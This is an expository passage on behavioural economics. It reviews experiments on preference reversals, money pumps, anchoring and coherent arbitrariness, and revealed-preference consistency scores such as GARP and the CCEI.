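In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. Fourteen students made every choice and set every price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings. To get honest prices, the experimenter spun the wheel to set a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, the student played it. Students did best under this procedure by stating exactly what each bet was worth to them, because a higher price could make them miss offers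 they would have liked to accept and a lower one could make them sell for too little.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973) reports reversals there too, both for bets that lose money on average and for bets that make money on average. In one pair, gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer one put a higher price on the long shot.

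The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted these findings. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that the students didn't care about imaginary money, were indifferent between the bets, or quoted high selling prices out of a habit of haggling. Another was that the experimenters were psychologists, whom students suspect of deceiving them. So Grether and Plott let students declare themselves indifferent, paid some of them according to one randomly drawn decision, and in a second experiment avoided the language of buying and selling. The reversals persisted despite these changes, and were more common among the students who played for money.

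| Experiment | Of those who chose the safer bet, share who priced the long shot higher | Of those who chose the long shot, share who priced the safer bet higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, imaginary bets | 56% | 11% |
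| Grether and Plott, real bets | 70% | 13% |

### Could it be noise?

If people slipped at random, we would expect some reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether slips alone could produce their numbers. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet with probability p, and that they report the opposite of their true preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the safer bet wins both the choice and the pricing, d the share in which the long shot wins both, and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The slip rates then cancel out, leaving

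p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side is at most 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. In the three experiments, the right side was roughly 0.27 to 0.31, so no value of p fits. Even the closest fit, p equal to one half, would require the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, but their frequencies were very different.

This calculation assumes that slips are equally likely in either direction, so it doesn't cover a subtler kind of noise. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) discusses the idea that people have only a rough range of prices in mind. No sensible person would price the safer bet above $4, but a wide range of prices for the long shot can seem reasonable. If someone picks at random between $3.40 and $3.90 for the safer bet and between $3 and $9 for the long shot,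 the long shot gets the higher price about 89% of the time. Although each price is noisy, the reversals regularly run in one direction, so they count as a bias by the definition used here.

Lichtenstein and Slovic favoured a different explanation, that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The long shot needs a large adjustment and the safer bet hardly any. In their first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while prices for the safer bets averaged 7 cents below. In their second, raising the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's made more people price the long shot above the safer bet but did not affect which bet they chose. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out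 that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted that he hadn't thought about the odds when setting the price, though he had looked at them when choosing.

### Circular preferences or wrong prices

The woman who chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $6 has circular preferences only if she would be equally happy with each bet or its price in cash, as the prices are supposed to show. In that case, she ranks the long shot level with $6, $6 above $3.50, $3.50 level with the safer bet, and the safer bet above the long shot.

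Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell whether a reversal comes from circular choices or wrong prices. They also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash, and looked at reversals in which that sum fell between the two prices. For our bettor, that sum might be $3.75. If her prices are right, she should take the long shot over $3.75 and $3.75 over the safer bet. Because she chose the safer bet over the long shot, her choices alone would then form a circle. If she instead takes $3.75 over the long shot, which she priced at $6, she overpriced it.

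| Long shot or cash? | Safer bet or cash? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long shot | Cash | Circular choices | 10% |
| Cash | Cash | Long shot overpriced | 66% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet underpriced | 6% |
| Cash | Safer bet | Both prices wrong | 18% |

Tversky and colleagues also changed how they paid participants. Some economists had objected that random offers give people a reason to state honest prices only if those people obey the independence axiom, because the offer and the bet together form a larger lottery. The researchers therefore used the prices only to rank the bets. A participant might play the bet she had chosen from a pair or the bet she had priced higher, but she never had to sell anything. Reversals remained common, so the objection could not explain them.

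They concluded that people give more weight to sums of money when asked to answer in money, an effect they call scale compatibility. This effect also predicts reversals when no chance is involved. They found that people will choose a smaller payment soon over a larger one years later, yet put a higher price on the larger one.

About nine in ten of these reversals don't involve intransitive choices. For most of these people, a utility function could rationalise their choices, both between the bets and between each bet and the cash. Their prices are orderly too. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 70% of the students never priced a safer bet above the long shot it was paired with. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the choices with the prices. An observer who had collected only one or the other would have seen a consistent person and drawn the wrong conclusion about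 how she would answer the other question. Consistency in either her choices or her prices is therefore poor evidence that she has a ranking of these bets that stays the same across circumstances, though both show that she wants money.

### Preferences made on the spot, or found with practice

Slovic came to think that people often have no ranking of such bets until somebody asks. They then construct a preference from whatever the question makes prominent, so a question about prices and a question about choices produce different preferences. One student in the roulette experiment gave a similar account, saying that his view of what the long shot was worth changed when he saw it alone because he was no longer comparing it with anything. If Slovic is right, neither ranking is the real one. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already warned in 1971 that utilities inferred from either bids or choices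 "should be regarded with suspicion".

Plott drew a different lesson from the same experiments. In 1996 he proposed what became known as the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but don't yet know how to act on them in an unfamiliar task. On this view, the errors disappear with practice, real incentives and feedback, and people's choices come to reflect their preferences. An experiment in which students price strange bets once would then test them when they are most prone to error. Markets, where people trade repeatedly and lose money on their mistakes, would be a better place to look for consistent preferences.

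If preferences are discovered, reversals should fade as people learn, and a person should end up with the same ranking however they learn. If preferences are constructed, experience may still remove the reversals, but the final ranking should depend on the kind of experience.

### Taking the bettors' money

Someone who reverses can be money-pumped. With the prices above, the experimenter sells the woman the long shot for $6, lets her swap it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buys that bet back for $3.50. The experimenter then has both bets again and $2.50 of her money. After the roulette experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of their students and explained this procedure to some of them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the pump, and two refused to change anything. One student conceded that he was using two inconsistent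 models but said they were "sound enough" for betting and he wouldn't change them.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experiment Settings*, had people make such trades and lose the money. According to a review by Loomes and colleagues, people who lost money each time they reversed quickly stopped reversing, and they also avoided the trap in new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson carried over even to hypothetical gambles with non-monetary prizes, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that explaining the pump with made-up examples was enough, without taking anything from participants.

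These results are good evidence that people can become consistent quickly. It is harder to say whether they reveal an earlier preference, because someone can escape a money pump by removing the inconsistency in any way. Our bettor would be safe if she cut her price for the long shot below $3.50. She would also be safe if she kept her prices and started choosing the long shot. Either change would give her a single ranking, but it wouldn't show that she had that ranking before.

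Which answer people changed is more informative. Cherry and colleagues found that people mainly lowered their prices for long shots, the answers that Tversky and colleagues had identified as out of line with people's own choices. Plott's view would predict this if the choices were right all along. But the long shot's price is also the easiest answer to change. A bet that pays at most $4 can't sensibly be priced at $6, so someone who chose it over a long shot she priced at $6 has to lower the long shot's price if she wants to keep her choice and escape the pump. Cherry and Shogren also found that people who had been through the pump, or had only heard it explained, put lower prices on unlikely prizes outside the reversal tasks, where nobody was exploiting them. They may have noticed a general error in how they price unlikely prizes, or they may only have learnt a rule that long shots are dangerous.

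### What markets do

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from any of this. Outside confidence tricks, people seldom lose money within minutes to someone exploiting their inconsistencies. A trader in a market usually learns only the going price and whether she has bought or sold.

Cox and Grether (1996) ran a repeated auction in which the person asking the lowest price sells her bet and receives the second-lowest price asked. Over the repetitions, reversals became somewhat less frequent and much less concentrated in one direction. Collins and James (2015) count this among the successes in reducing an effect that had withstood all of Grether and Plott's changes of method. Loomes and colleagues suggest another possible cause of the decline, which they call shaping. The market price in this kind of auction is one of the lowest asking prices. If people who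 are unsure of a bet's value move their asking prices towards the last market price they saw, those asking prices will fall, and they will fall furthest for long shots, which have the most room to fall. Reversals would then decline even if people had learned nothing about what the bets were worth to them. In Cox and Grether's data, asking prices did follow earlier market prices.

To reduce this problem, Loomes and colleagues used the median bid or asking price as the market price, which doesn't pull the whole group up or down. They put 175 students into 33 small trading groups. One bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the other an 81% chance of £4. Each group held six rounds of buying and six of selling for each bet, and at the end every student chose once between the bets. One randomly drawn decision counted for real.

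With first-round selling prices, 49 students chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher, while 10 did the opposite. By the sixth round the figures were 42 and 19, so reversals were no less common but more evenly split between the two directions. With buying prices, the figures barely changed, from 39 and 10 to 41 and 12. The same auctions did reduce another well-known inconsistency, people's tendency to demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. For the long shot, the average gap fell from £1.46 to £0.53. The students evidently learned something about trading, but it didn't bring their prices into line with their choices.

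Plott's defenders could reply that six rounds were too few, or that the students needed to see the bets played out, which happened only at the end. They could also object that the students chose only once, but Loomes and colleagues answer that people usually become more cautious when they choose between gambles repeatedly, which would move them towards the safer bet and produce more reversals. The result still weakens the claim that market experience in general reveals a consistent ranking. A student who asks £4.25 for a long shot gets no signal that she would have chosen £3.75 over it.

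The most direct evidence that experience can train preferences comes from auctions of coffee mugs. Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001), who ran repeated ten-person auctions under two pricing rules. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, buyers raised their bids and sellers lowered their asking prices. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set it, buyers lowered their bids and sellers raised their asking prices. The convergence under the first rule therefore doesn't show that practice reveals people's true valuations, because practice under the second rule drove the valuations apart.

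The experiment used mugs, not gambles, and prices for other things may be less pliable, though people's prices can even follow arbitrary numbers they have just seen. But the experiment shows why consistency after training is weak evidence of a preference before it. To show that the preference was there before, an experimenter would have to train people in ways that push in different directions and find that they still arrive at the same ranking. The money-pump experiments used only one kind of lesson, so they leave Plott's hypothesis possible. They do support the more modest claim that many people will treat a reversal as a mistake once they see what it costs, and will usually correct the price rather than the choice.

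## Orderly prices built on arbitrary numbers

The mug auctions shaped people's prices over several rounds, but a single number can also shift the price a person states, even when the person can see that it is irrelevant to the goods. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the number an anchor. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then estimated the true figure, and higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates.

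Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, applied the same method to prices. They showed 55 MIT business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number (their US government ID number). Then they stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, and a random-price rule like the one in Lichtenstein and Slovic's roulette experiment gave the students a reason to state their true maximum.

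The average prices for four of the products were:

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

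Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low ones. Yet more than 95% of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the prices are sensible relative to one another but their overall level depends on an arbitrary number.

### Paying people to hear a scream

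Someone who has never tasted a wine may reasonably be unsure what it is worth to her. Ariely and colleagues therefore switched to something people could sample before pricing it, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. They played it for 30 seconds to 132 people, mostly MIT students. One group then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another considered the same question for 50 cents, and a third got no such question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the scream, three times for each length. The same kind of random-price rule determined whether they heard each sound and how much they received.

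People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, against 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents. The gap did not close over the nine rounds. All three groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices for different lengths were about the same whatever the anchor. The 50-cent anchor also led people to hear fewer sounds than the 10-cent anchor did, 2.8 on average against 4.5, and to earn less, $1.53 against $2.16.

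Higher stakes didn't remove the effect. In the next experiment, 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into an amount between $0 and $9.99. They then priced sounds ten times as long as before, with ten times the money at stake. Students with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the rest asked for $3.55.

A market did not remove the effect of the arbitrary number. Ariely and colleagues put 53 students into groups of six to eight and had them bid to be paid for listening to a sound. The three lowest bidders in each group heard the sound, and each received the fourth-lowest bid. The average payment was 8 cents a sound in groups that had first been asked about 10 cents, and 59 cents in groups that had first been asked about $1. Bids within each group converged over the rounds, but the difference between the two sets of groups remained. The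 students were learning from one another's bids, and everyone in a group had started from the same arbitrary number.

In a fifth experiment, 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds and considered a different payment before pricing each one. Half considered 10 cents, then 50, then 90, and half considered the same amounts in reverse. For the third sound, students who had started at 90 cents and had just considered 10 asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 and had just considered 90 asked for 45. The first number mattered more than the latest one, although it had come with a different sound. If the students had taken these anchors as hints about what the sounds were worth, later hints should have counted as much as the first.

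### What an observer would conclude

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices in mind rather than an exact figure. A woman whose social security number ends in 25 might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Both ranges include $25, so they don't settle whether she would pay that much for either bottle, but she has to answer. Suppose she says yes to the average wine. To be consistent, she must then say yes to the rare wine at $25 too. When she names her highest prices, both must be at least $25, with the rare wine higher. Her answers fit together because she remembers the first one and makes the later ones agree with it.

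Suppose an observer meets one participant in the scream experiment just after she has answered the anchor question. She asks for 40 cents for 10 seconds, 60 cents for 30 seconds and 80 cents for a minute. Her prices rise with the length of the sound, as they should if she dislikes it. She gives nearly the same prices in later rounds, so they aren't noise. She turns down 55 cents for 30 seconds and accepts 65, so she acts on her prices. The observer draws a line between her prices for 30 seconds and a minute, and correctly predicts that she will want 70 cents for 45 seconds. He concludes that 30 seconds of the scream is exactly as bad for her as losing 60 cents.

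His conclusion is probably wrong, even though all of his predictions were right. If her anchor had been 10 cents instead of 50, she might have asked for 40 cents for the same half-minute and set her other prices in just as orderly a way. An orderly record is about as likely from someone who remembers an accidental first answer as from someone with a settled valuation. In the earlier table's terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so he can't tell from the record which she is.

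Collecting more of her prices wouldn't help, because they would all be consistent with the first. Trying a second anchor on her wouldn't help much either, since the first would still influence her prices. Another person who asked for 40 cents might simply mind the noise less.

Randomly assigning different anchors to many people exposes the mistake. The groups should then contain similar mixtures of people who can and can't stand the noise, so if their average prices differ by more than chance would explain, the anchor must be responsible. This comparison shows the anchor's average effect, but not how much of one woman's 60 cents reflects the anchor and how much reflects her dislike of the noise.

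### Weaker effects in later experiments

Other researchers have often found much smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran four experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using random numbers from a computer as anchors. In oneLot of results, students stated selling prices for six goods. For five of the goods, students with the highest fifth of numbers asked for 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as those with the lowest fifth. The difference was large and statistically significant only for the sixth, a financial calculator. In the original study, all six ratios were above 2. Fudenberg and colleagues found no significant differences between the top and bottom fifths for buying prices, and no anchoring for simple lotteries. They concluded that anchoring is real but small.

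The change of anchor may explain part of the gap. In an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, a third of participants thought a number taken from their social security number was informative. People may be quicker to dismiss a number that a computer has just produced. The Los Angeles researchers also used different goods, and in most of their experiments they explained to students why honest prices were best, but leaving out that explanation made little difference.

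Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated the scream experiment. The 50-cent group asked for about 29% more than the 10-cent group. That was roughly half the original difference and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25). They also argued for caution about first findings in general. How often a significant result is false depends on how likely the effect was beforehand, how powerful the test was and how many researchers were looking for it.

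Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that this was not a failure to replicate, because the new data were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. They divided the difference between the groups' average prices by the standard deviation, which measures how widely prices vary within the groups. The resulting effect was 0.94 in the original study and 0.26 in the repetition, but the repetition's data were compatible with anything up to 0.64. Nearly half of the prices in the repetition were 10 cents or less, which left the low-anchor group little room to go lower. Simonsohn and colleagues also argued that the original results were too strong to be explained by selective reporting. Simonsohn gets a similar result each year when he runs the social security study in his own class.

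Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of anchoring on prices, including four from the original paper. They measured the effect by the correlation between anchor and price, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The pooled correlation was 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.34. It was 0.21 for explicitly random anchors, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the six products in the original study. It was 0.42 when the anchor had some relevance to the product, such as a price that someone else had paid. Financial incentives made no discernible difference. The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Li and colleagues also warned that some small studies with weak effects may never have been published, in which case 0.27 would be too high.

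A larger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, puts the average effect at 0.83 standard deviations and finds that it stays large after corrections for publication bias. But it covers numerical judgements of every kind, including estimates of facts, so it is weak evidence about whether people know what things are worth to them. If half the participants see a high anchor and half a low one, a correlation of 0.27 corresponds to roughly 0.55 standard deviations. If prices also followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the high-anchor group would ask for more than one from the low-anchor group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% with no anchoring and 75% with the original scream result.

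In later studies, an irrelevant number usually explains only a small part of the differences between people's prices, and it sometimes has no detectable effect. These results don't support Ariely and colleagues' sweeping claim that their business students "did not have, or were unable to retrieve personal values for ordinary products". But the effect is still enough to make one person's orderly prices unreliable as a measure of exact worth, especially for unfamiliar, hard-to-price things.

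A price can resist an arbitrary anchor when people can calculate it from known dollar amounts instead of consulting their feelings, as students could with the lotteries in Los Angeles. An even chance of winning $100 or nothing pays $50 on average, and students asked for an average of $47 to give it up. Chapman and Johnson did find strong anchoring with a lottery that paid $287 with a 17% chance and $18.50 otherwise, but few people could work out its average payout in their heads.

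### Orderings, quantities and exact worth

The ordering of the options has held up much better than the prices themselves. In Los Angeles, all five groups of students put a higher average price on the keyboard than on the mouse, and on a 25% chance of $100 than on a 10% chance. After the high-stakes scream experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked the students to rank the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding spoiled milk. Students with high and low anchors ranked it about the same, although they had put very different prices on it.

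Prices also still depend on quantity, but less than one person's series of prices suggests. In the same experiment, students who priced the shortest sound first wanted $3.78 for 100 seconds, while those who priced the longest first wanted $5.16 for 600 seconds, or 37% more for six times as much noise. But when the first group reached the 600-second sound, they wanted $7.15, or 89% more than their first price. Frederick and Fischhoff found a similar pattern in 1998 with household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The difference in price between a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as big when the same people priced both as when different people priced each.

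People respond more strongly to a difference when they can see it. The observer in the earlier example would therefore be right that the woman wants more money for a longer scream, but would probably overestimate how much the extra half-minute matters to her.

The exact rate at which people trade one thing for another is less stable, even when neither is money. In their last experiment, Ariely and colleagues had 59 people in Berkeley choose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the scream. Those who had first considered one minute of the scream would endure an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink. Those who had first considered three minutes would endure 162 seconds. Both groups would endure more to avoid a larger drink.

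A person can have a goal without a fixed exchange rate of this kind. Whatever anchor the woman in the scream experiment saw, she would take the shorter sound if both paid the same, and the higher payment if both lasted equally long. Her choices tend to promote quiet and money even when circumstances change, which is what having those goals means here. The case for a goal would be weaker if circumstances changed whether she sought the noise or avoided it. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005) discusses that possibility using Mark Twain's story of a boy who gets his friends to pay to whitewash a fence by presenting it as a rare treat. But nothing in the scream experiments suggests that an anchor could make people pay to hear the scream.

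The exchange rate matters when her goals conflict. Within her range of acceptable prices, how much she wants quiet and money doesn't determine whether she will take 50 cents for half a minute of noise. An observer can say that she wants both, and that she would accept $20 and refuse a penny. But the only utility function he can find that gives the exact point at which one outweighs the other is the one her first answer happened to create.

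Her range resembles the preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If she has no strict preference between hearing the noise for 50 cents and sitting in silence for nothing, raising the payment to 51 cents may not give her one. Sticking to a first price protects people much as Thornley's policy protects an agent with gaps, because nobody can lead them through a cycle of choices. It also hides the gap, because after one answer, a person who had no exact price behaves almost the same as someone who had one all along.

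This matters to anyone who uses people's choices to decide what is good for them. When someone agrees to listen to half a minute of noise for 50 cents, economists often infer that the deal left her better off. Ariely and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow if a different first question would have led her to refuse. Her choices are good evidence that she would be better off with less noise or more money, but an official deciding how much to pay people who live under a flight path needs to know how much money makes up for a given amount of noise.

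## Scoring the consistency of spending choices

Participants in the scream experiments named their own prices. Shoppers face fixed prices and decide how much of each thing to buy, but their purchases can also be inconsistent with one another.

### A shopper who contradicts herself

Suppose a woman spends $10 a week on apples and pears. In the first week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys two apples and four pears. In the second week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys four apples and two pears.

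In the first week, four apples and two pears would have cost her only $8, leaving $2 for extra fruit. She bought two apples and four pears instead, so if she prefers more fruit to less, she strictly prefers that bundle. In the second week, that bundle would have cost $8, but she bought four apples and two pears, so by the same reasoning she strictly prefers those. No utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

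The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer ones. A shopper who buys A when she could afford B reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If she also buys B when she could afford C, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as C. Under GARP, if she has revealed that she likes A at least as much as B, directly or through a chain of choices of any length, she never buys B when A would have cost less.

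In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function, rising with every extra apple or pear, for which each purchase was the best the shopper could afford. (Without the condition that more is better, the test would be empty, since someone indifferent between all bundles could buy anything.) As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out, such a function exists exactly when we can find two numbers for each purchase t: a utility u(t), and a positive number λ(t) for roughly what an extra dollar was worth to her at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, they must satisfy

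u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices).

In other words, switching from t to s can't have added more utility than the extra dollars it would have cost were worth. For the fruit, this requires u(2) − u(1) ≤ −2λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

If she had instead bought four apples and three pears in the first week and three apples and four pears in the second, the other bundle would have cost $11 each time. She would then pass, because setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. A utility of 0.5 for either bundle and 0 for the other would also work, so her purchases don't show which bundle she likes better. Many utility functions usually fit a record that passes.

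### From pass or fail to a score

The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how bad the contradictions in a record are. To calculate it, economists shrink every budget by the same fraction when working out what else the shopper could have afforded. If the woman's budgets are cut from $10 to $9, she could still have afforded the $8 bundles with money to spare, so the contradiction remains. At $8 she could only just have afforded them, so her purchases no longer reveal strict preferences and the contradiction disappears. Her CCEI is therefore 8/10, or 0.8. A record that satisfies GARP scores 1.

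Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this kind of test to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts, blue and red. The computer would pick one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. Participants received 25 cents a point for one of their decisions. A sloping line on the screen showed the possible divisions, and it changed with each decision. For example, a line might run from 80 points in blue and none in red to 40 in red and none in blue, so that getting one more red point meant giving up two blue ones.

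The average score was 0.881 and the median 0.930, while the lowest tenth scored 0.676 or less. People under 35 averaged 0.920 and people over 64 averaged 0.843. Only 269 participants, or 23%, satisfied GARP exactly.

Choi and colleagues held that choices can't be purposeful if no utility function fits them. Read literally, that would mean 77% of the panel chose without a purpose, although most of them presumably wanted the money. The paper also lists less drastic explanations for inconsistent choices, including slips in carrying out a choice, arithmetic errors and rules of thumb for saving effort. Someone with a clear aim could easily score 0.98 because of a few slips.

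GARP is also weaker than the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, because it requires a single ranking but no particular attitude to chance. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, measured the difference with data from an earlier experiment in which 154 people divided money among three accounts. One account had a known one-third probability of paying, while the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds.

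Someone wary of unknown odds might put the most into the account with known odds when the first unknown account is cheaper, and again when the second is cheaper. The first choice maximises expected utility only if she thinks the first unknown account has less than a one-third chance of paying. The second choice does so only if she thinks the same of the second unknown account, and she can't consistently think both. Yet she satisfies GARP if neither division was affordable when she chose the other.

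Twenty of the 154 participants (13%) satisfied GARP exactly, and none fitted expected utility exactly. Dembo and colleagues used the same method of shrinking budgets to score how nearly people fitted expected utility, and 29% scored above 0.9. On both the GARP and expected utility scores, participants who had to guess the probabilities were about as consistent as people in a matching experiment who knew them.

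### Random shoppers and orderly markets

A high score means little if almost any behaviour would have earned it. Suppose a shopper's income rises every year while prices stay the same. She could not have afforded any year's purchases in the years before it, so she passes GARP whatever she buys. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating shoppers who pick at random from the same budgets. The test is more powerful when more of these simulated shoppers fail it.

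Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers on budgets like those of the Dutch panel. All of them violated GARP, and their average CCEI was 0.659, compared with 0.881 for the real participants. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, but only about 5% of the random choosers did. A participant was therefore at least ten times as likely as a random chooser to score that high. But the lowest-scoring tenth of the panel scored about the same as an average random chooser or worse.

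The same check is useful for theories that try to explain inconsistent choices. Someone who picks x over y, y over z and z over x might still rank x first, y second and z third, but fail to notice x when only x and z are on offer. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, found that theories of limited attention, which allow for this kind of oversight, explained the choices of more of the inconsistent people in two experiments than a rival theory in which people first draw up a shortlist. But the attention theories also fitted more simulated random choices. When they do fit, they often barely narrow down the person's ranking. If the person in the example also picks x when all three options are available, 11 combinations of ranking and attention fit her choices under one version of the theory.

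Bronars's test builds on an argument the economist Gary Becker made in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Becker showed that a market can behave in an orderly way even if everyone in it chooses at random. If thousands of shoppers each spend $10 on apples and pears, and every way of dividing the money is equally likely, they spend an average of $5 each on apples. That buys five apples at $1 each, or two and a half at $2. The number of apples sold falls as the price rises, just as it would if the shoppers were weighing the price against how much they liked apples.

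The average purchases even fit a utility function. Someone whose utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears would always spend half her money on each, as the average random shopper does. With enough shoppers, their average purchases would have a CCEI of almost exactly 1, although the individual shoppers would score badly. An economist who had seen only total sales might conclude that people like a balanced mixture of fruit, even though none of these shoppers has any preference. The pattern comes from their budgets, because they can afford fewer apples when the price rises. Becker thought this was good for economics, since its predictions about markets could hold even if households were irrational. But it also means that a coherent total is no evidence that the individuals who produce it have goals.

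### Rules of thumb with perfect scores

Even a single person's perfect score is compatible with very different ways of choosing. In the Dutch experiment, each of these rules satisfies GARP:

| Rule | A utility function that fits |
| --- | --- |
| Put everything in the blue account | Blue points |
| Put everything in the cheaper account | Blue points plus red points |
| Put equal points in both | Points in the smaller account |
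| Spend half the budget on each | Blue points times red points |

The second, third and fourth rules make sense for someone who wants money. Using the cheaper account gives the highest average winnings, equal points remove all risk, and splitting the budget is a compromise between the two. But a person could also follow any of them just to finish quickly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may achieve consistency by adopting a simple rule in a complicated task, in which case their choices may not reveal their true preferences.

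The first rule, "everything in blue", is hard to reconcile with wanting money. It is a reasonable gamble when the line runs from 80 blue points to 40 red ones. But when the line runs from 40 blue to 80 red, it gives an even chance of 40 points when an even chance of 80 was available. Twenty-nine of the 1,182 participants almost always put everything in the same account.

To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the person's record, with the colours and prices swapped, and calculated the CCEI again. They could do this because the accounts were equally likely to pay, which made two blue points and four red ones worth the same as four blue and two red. Suppose red points cost twice as much as blue ones and someone buys two blue and four red. The mirror image is four blue and two red at the opposite prices, and the two choices together form exactly the contradiction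 in the fruit example. Anyone who puts more points in the more expensive account produces this contradiction.

With the mirror images included, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The stricter score is better evidence that a person was trying to win money, because it uses the experimenters' knowledge of what the points were for. GARP alone doesn't use that knowledge, so under it a lasting attachment to the colour blue is just as good a utility function as a liking for money. Near-perfect scores don't require a human chooser, since, according to Andrews, the language model GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on similar but simpler tests.

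### What a CCEI of 0.8 measures

Researchers often take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that a person wasted 20% of her income. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) objects that waste only makes sense relative to a goal the person could have achieved for less. If no utility function fits her purchases, it is unclear what that goal would be.

One answer is that she could have bought the same bundles more cheaply. The woman in the fruit example spent $20 over two weeks. If she had bought each bundle in the other week, she would have spent $16, which is indeed 20% less. But suppose she had bought five apples and no pears in the second week. That also costs $10, and would have cost $5 in the first week. Her CCEI is still 0.8, because a contradiction between two purchases disappears as soon as one of the two bundles drops out of reach. Swapping the weeks would now save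 her $7 out of $20, or 35%. (Echenique's own example uses the same proportions.)

The money-pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011, measures this second quantity. A trader could buy the first week's bundle at the second week's prices and sell it to the woman at the first week's prices, then do the reverse with the other bundle. He would make $4 from her original purchases and $7 from the altered ones, so the index is 20% in the first case and 35% in the second. This index also has a drawback, since a tiny change in what someone buys can make it jump.

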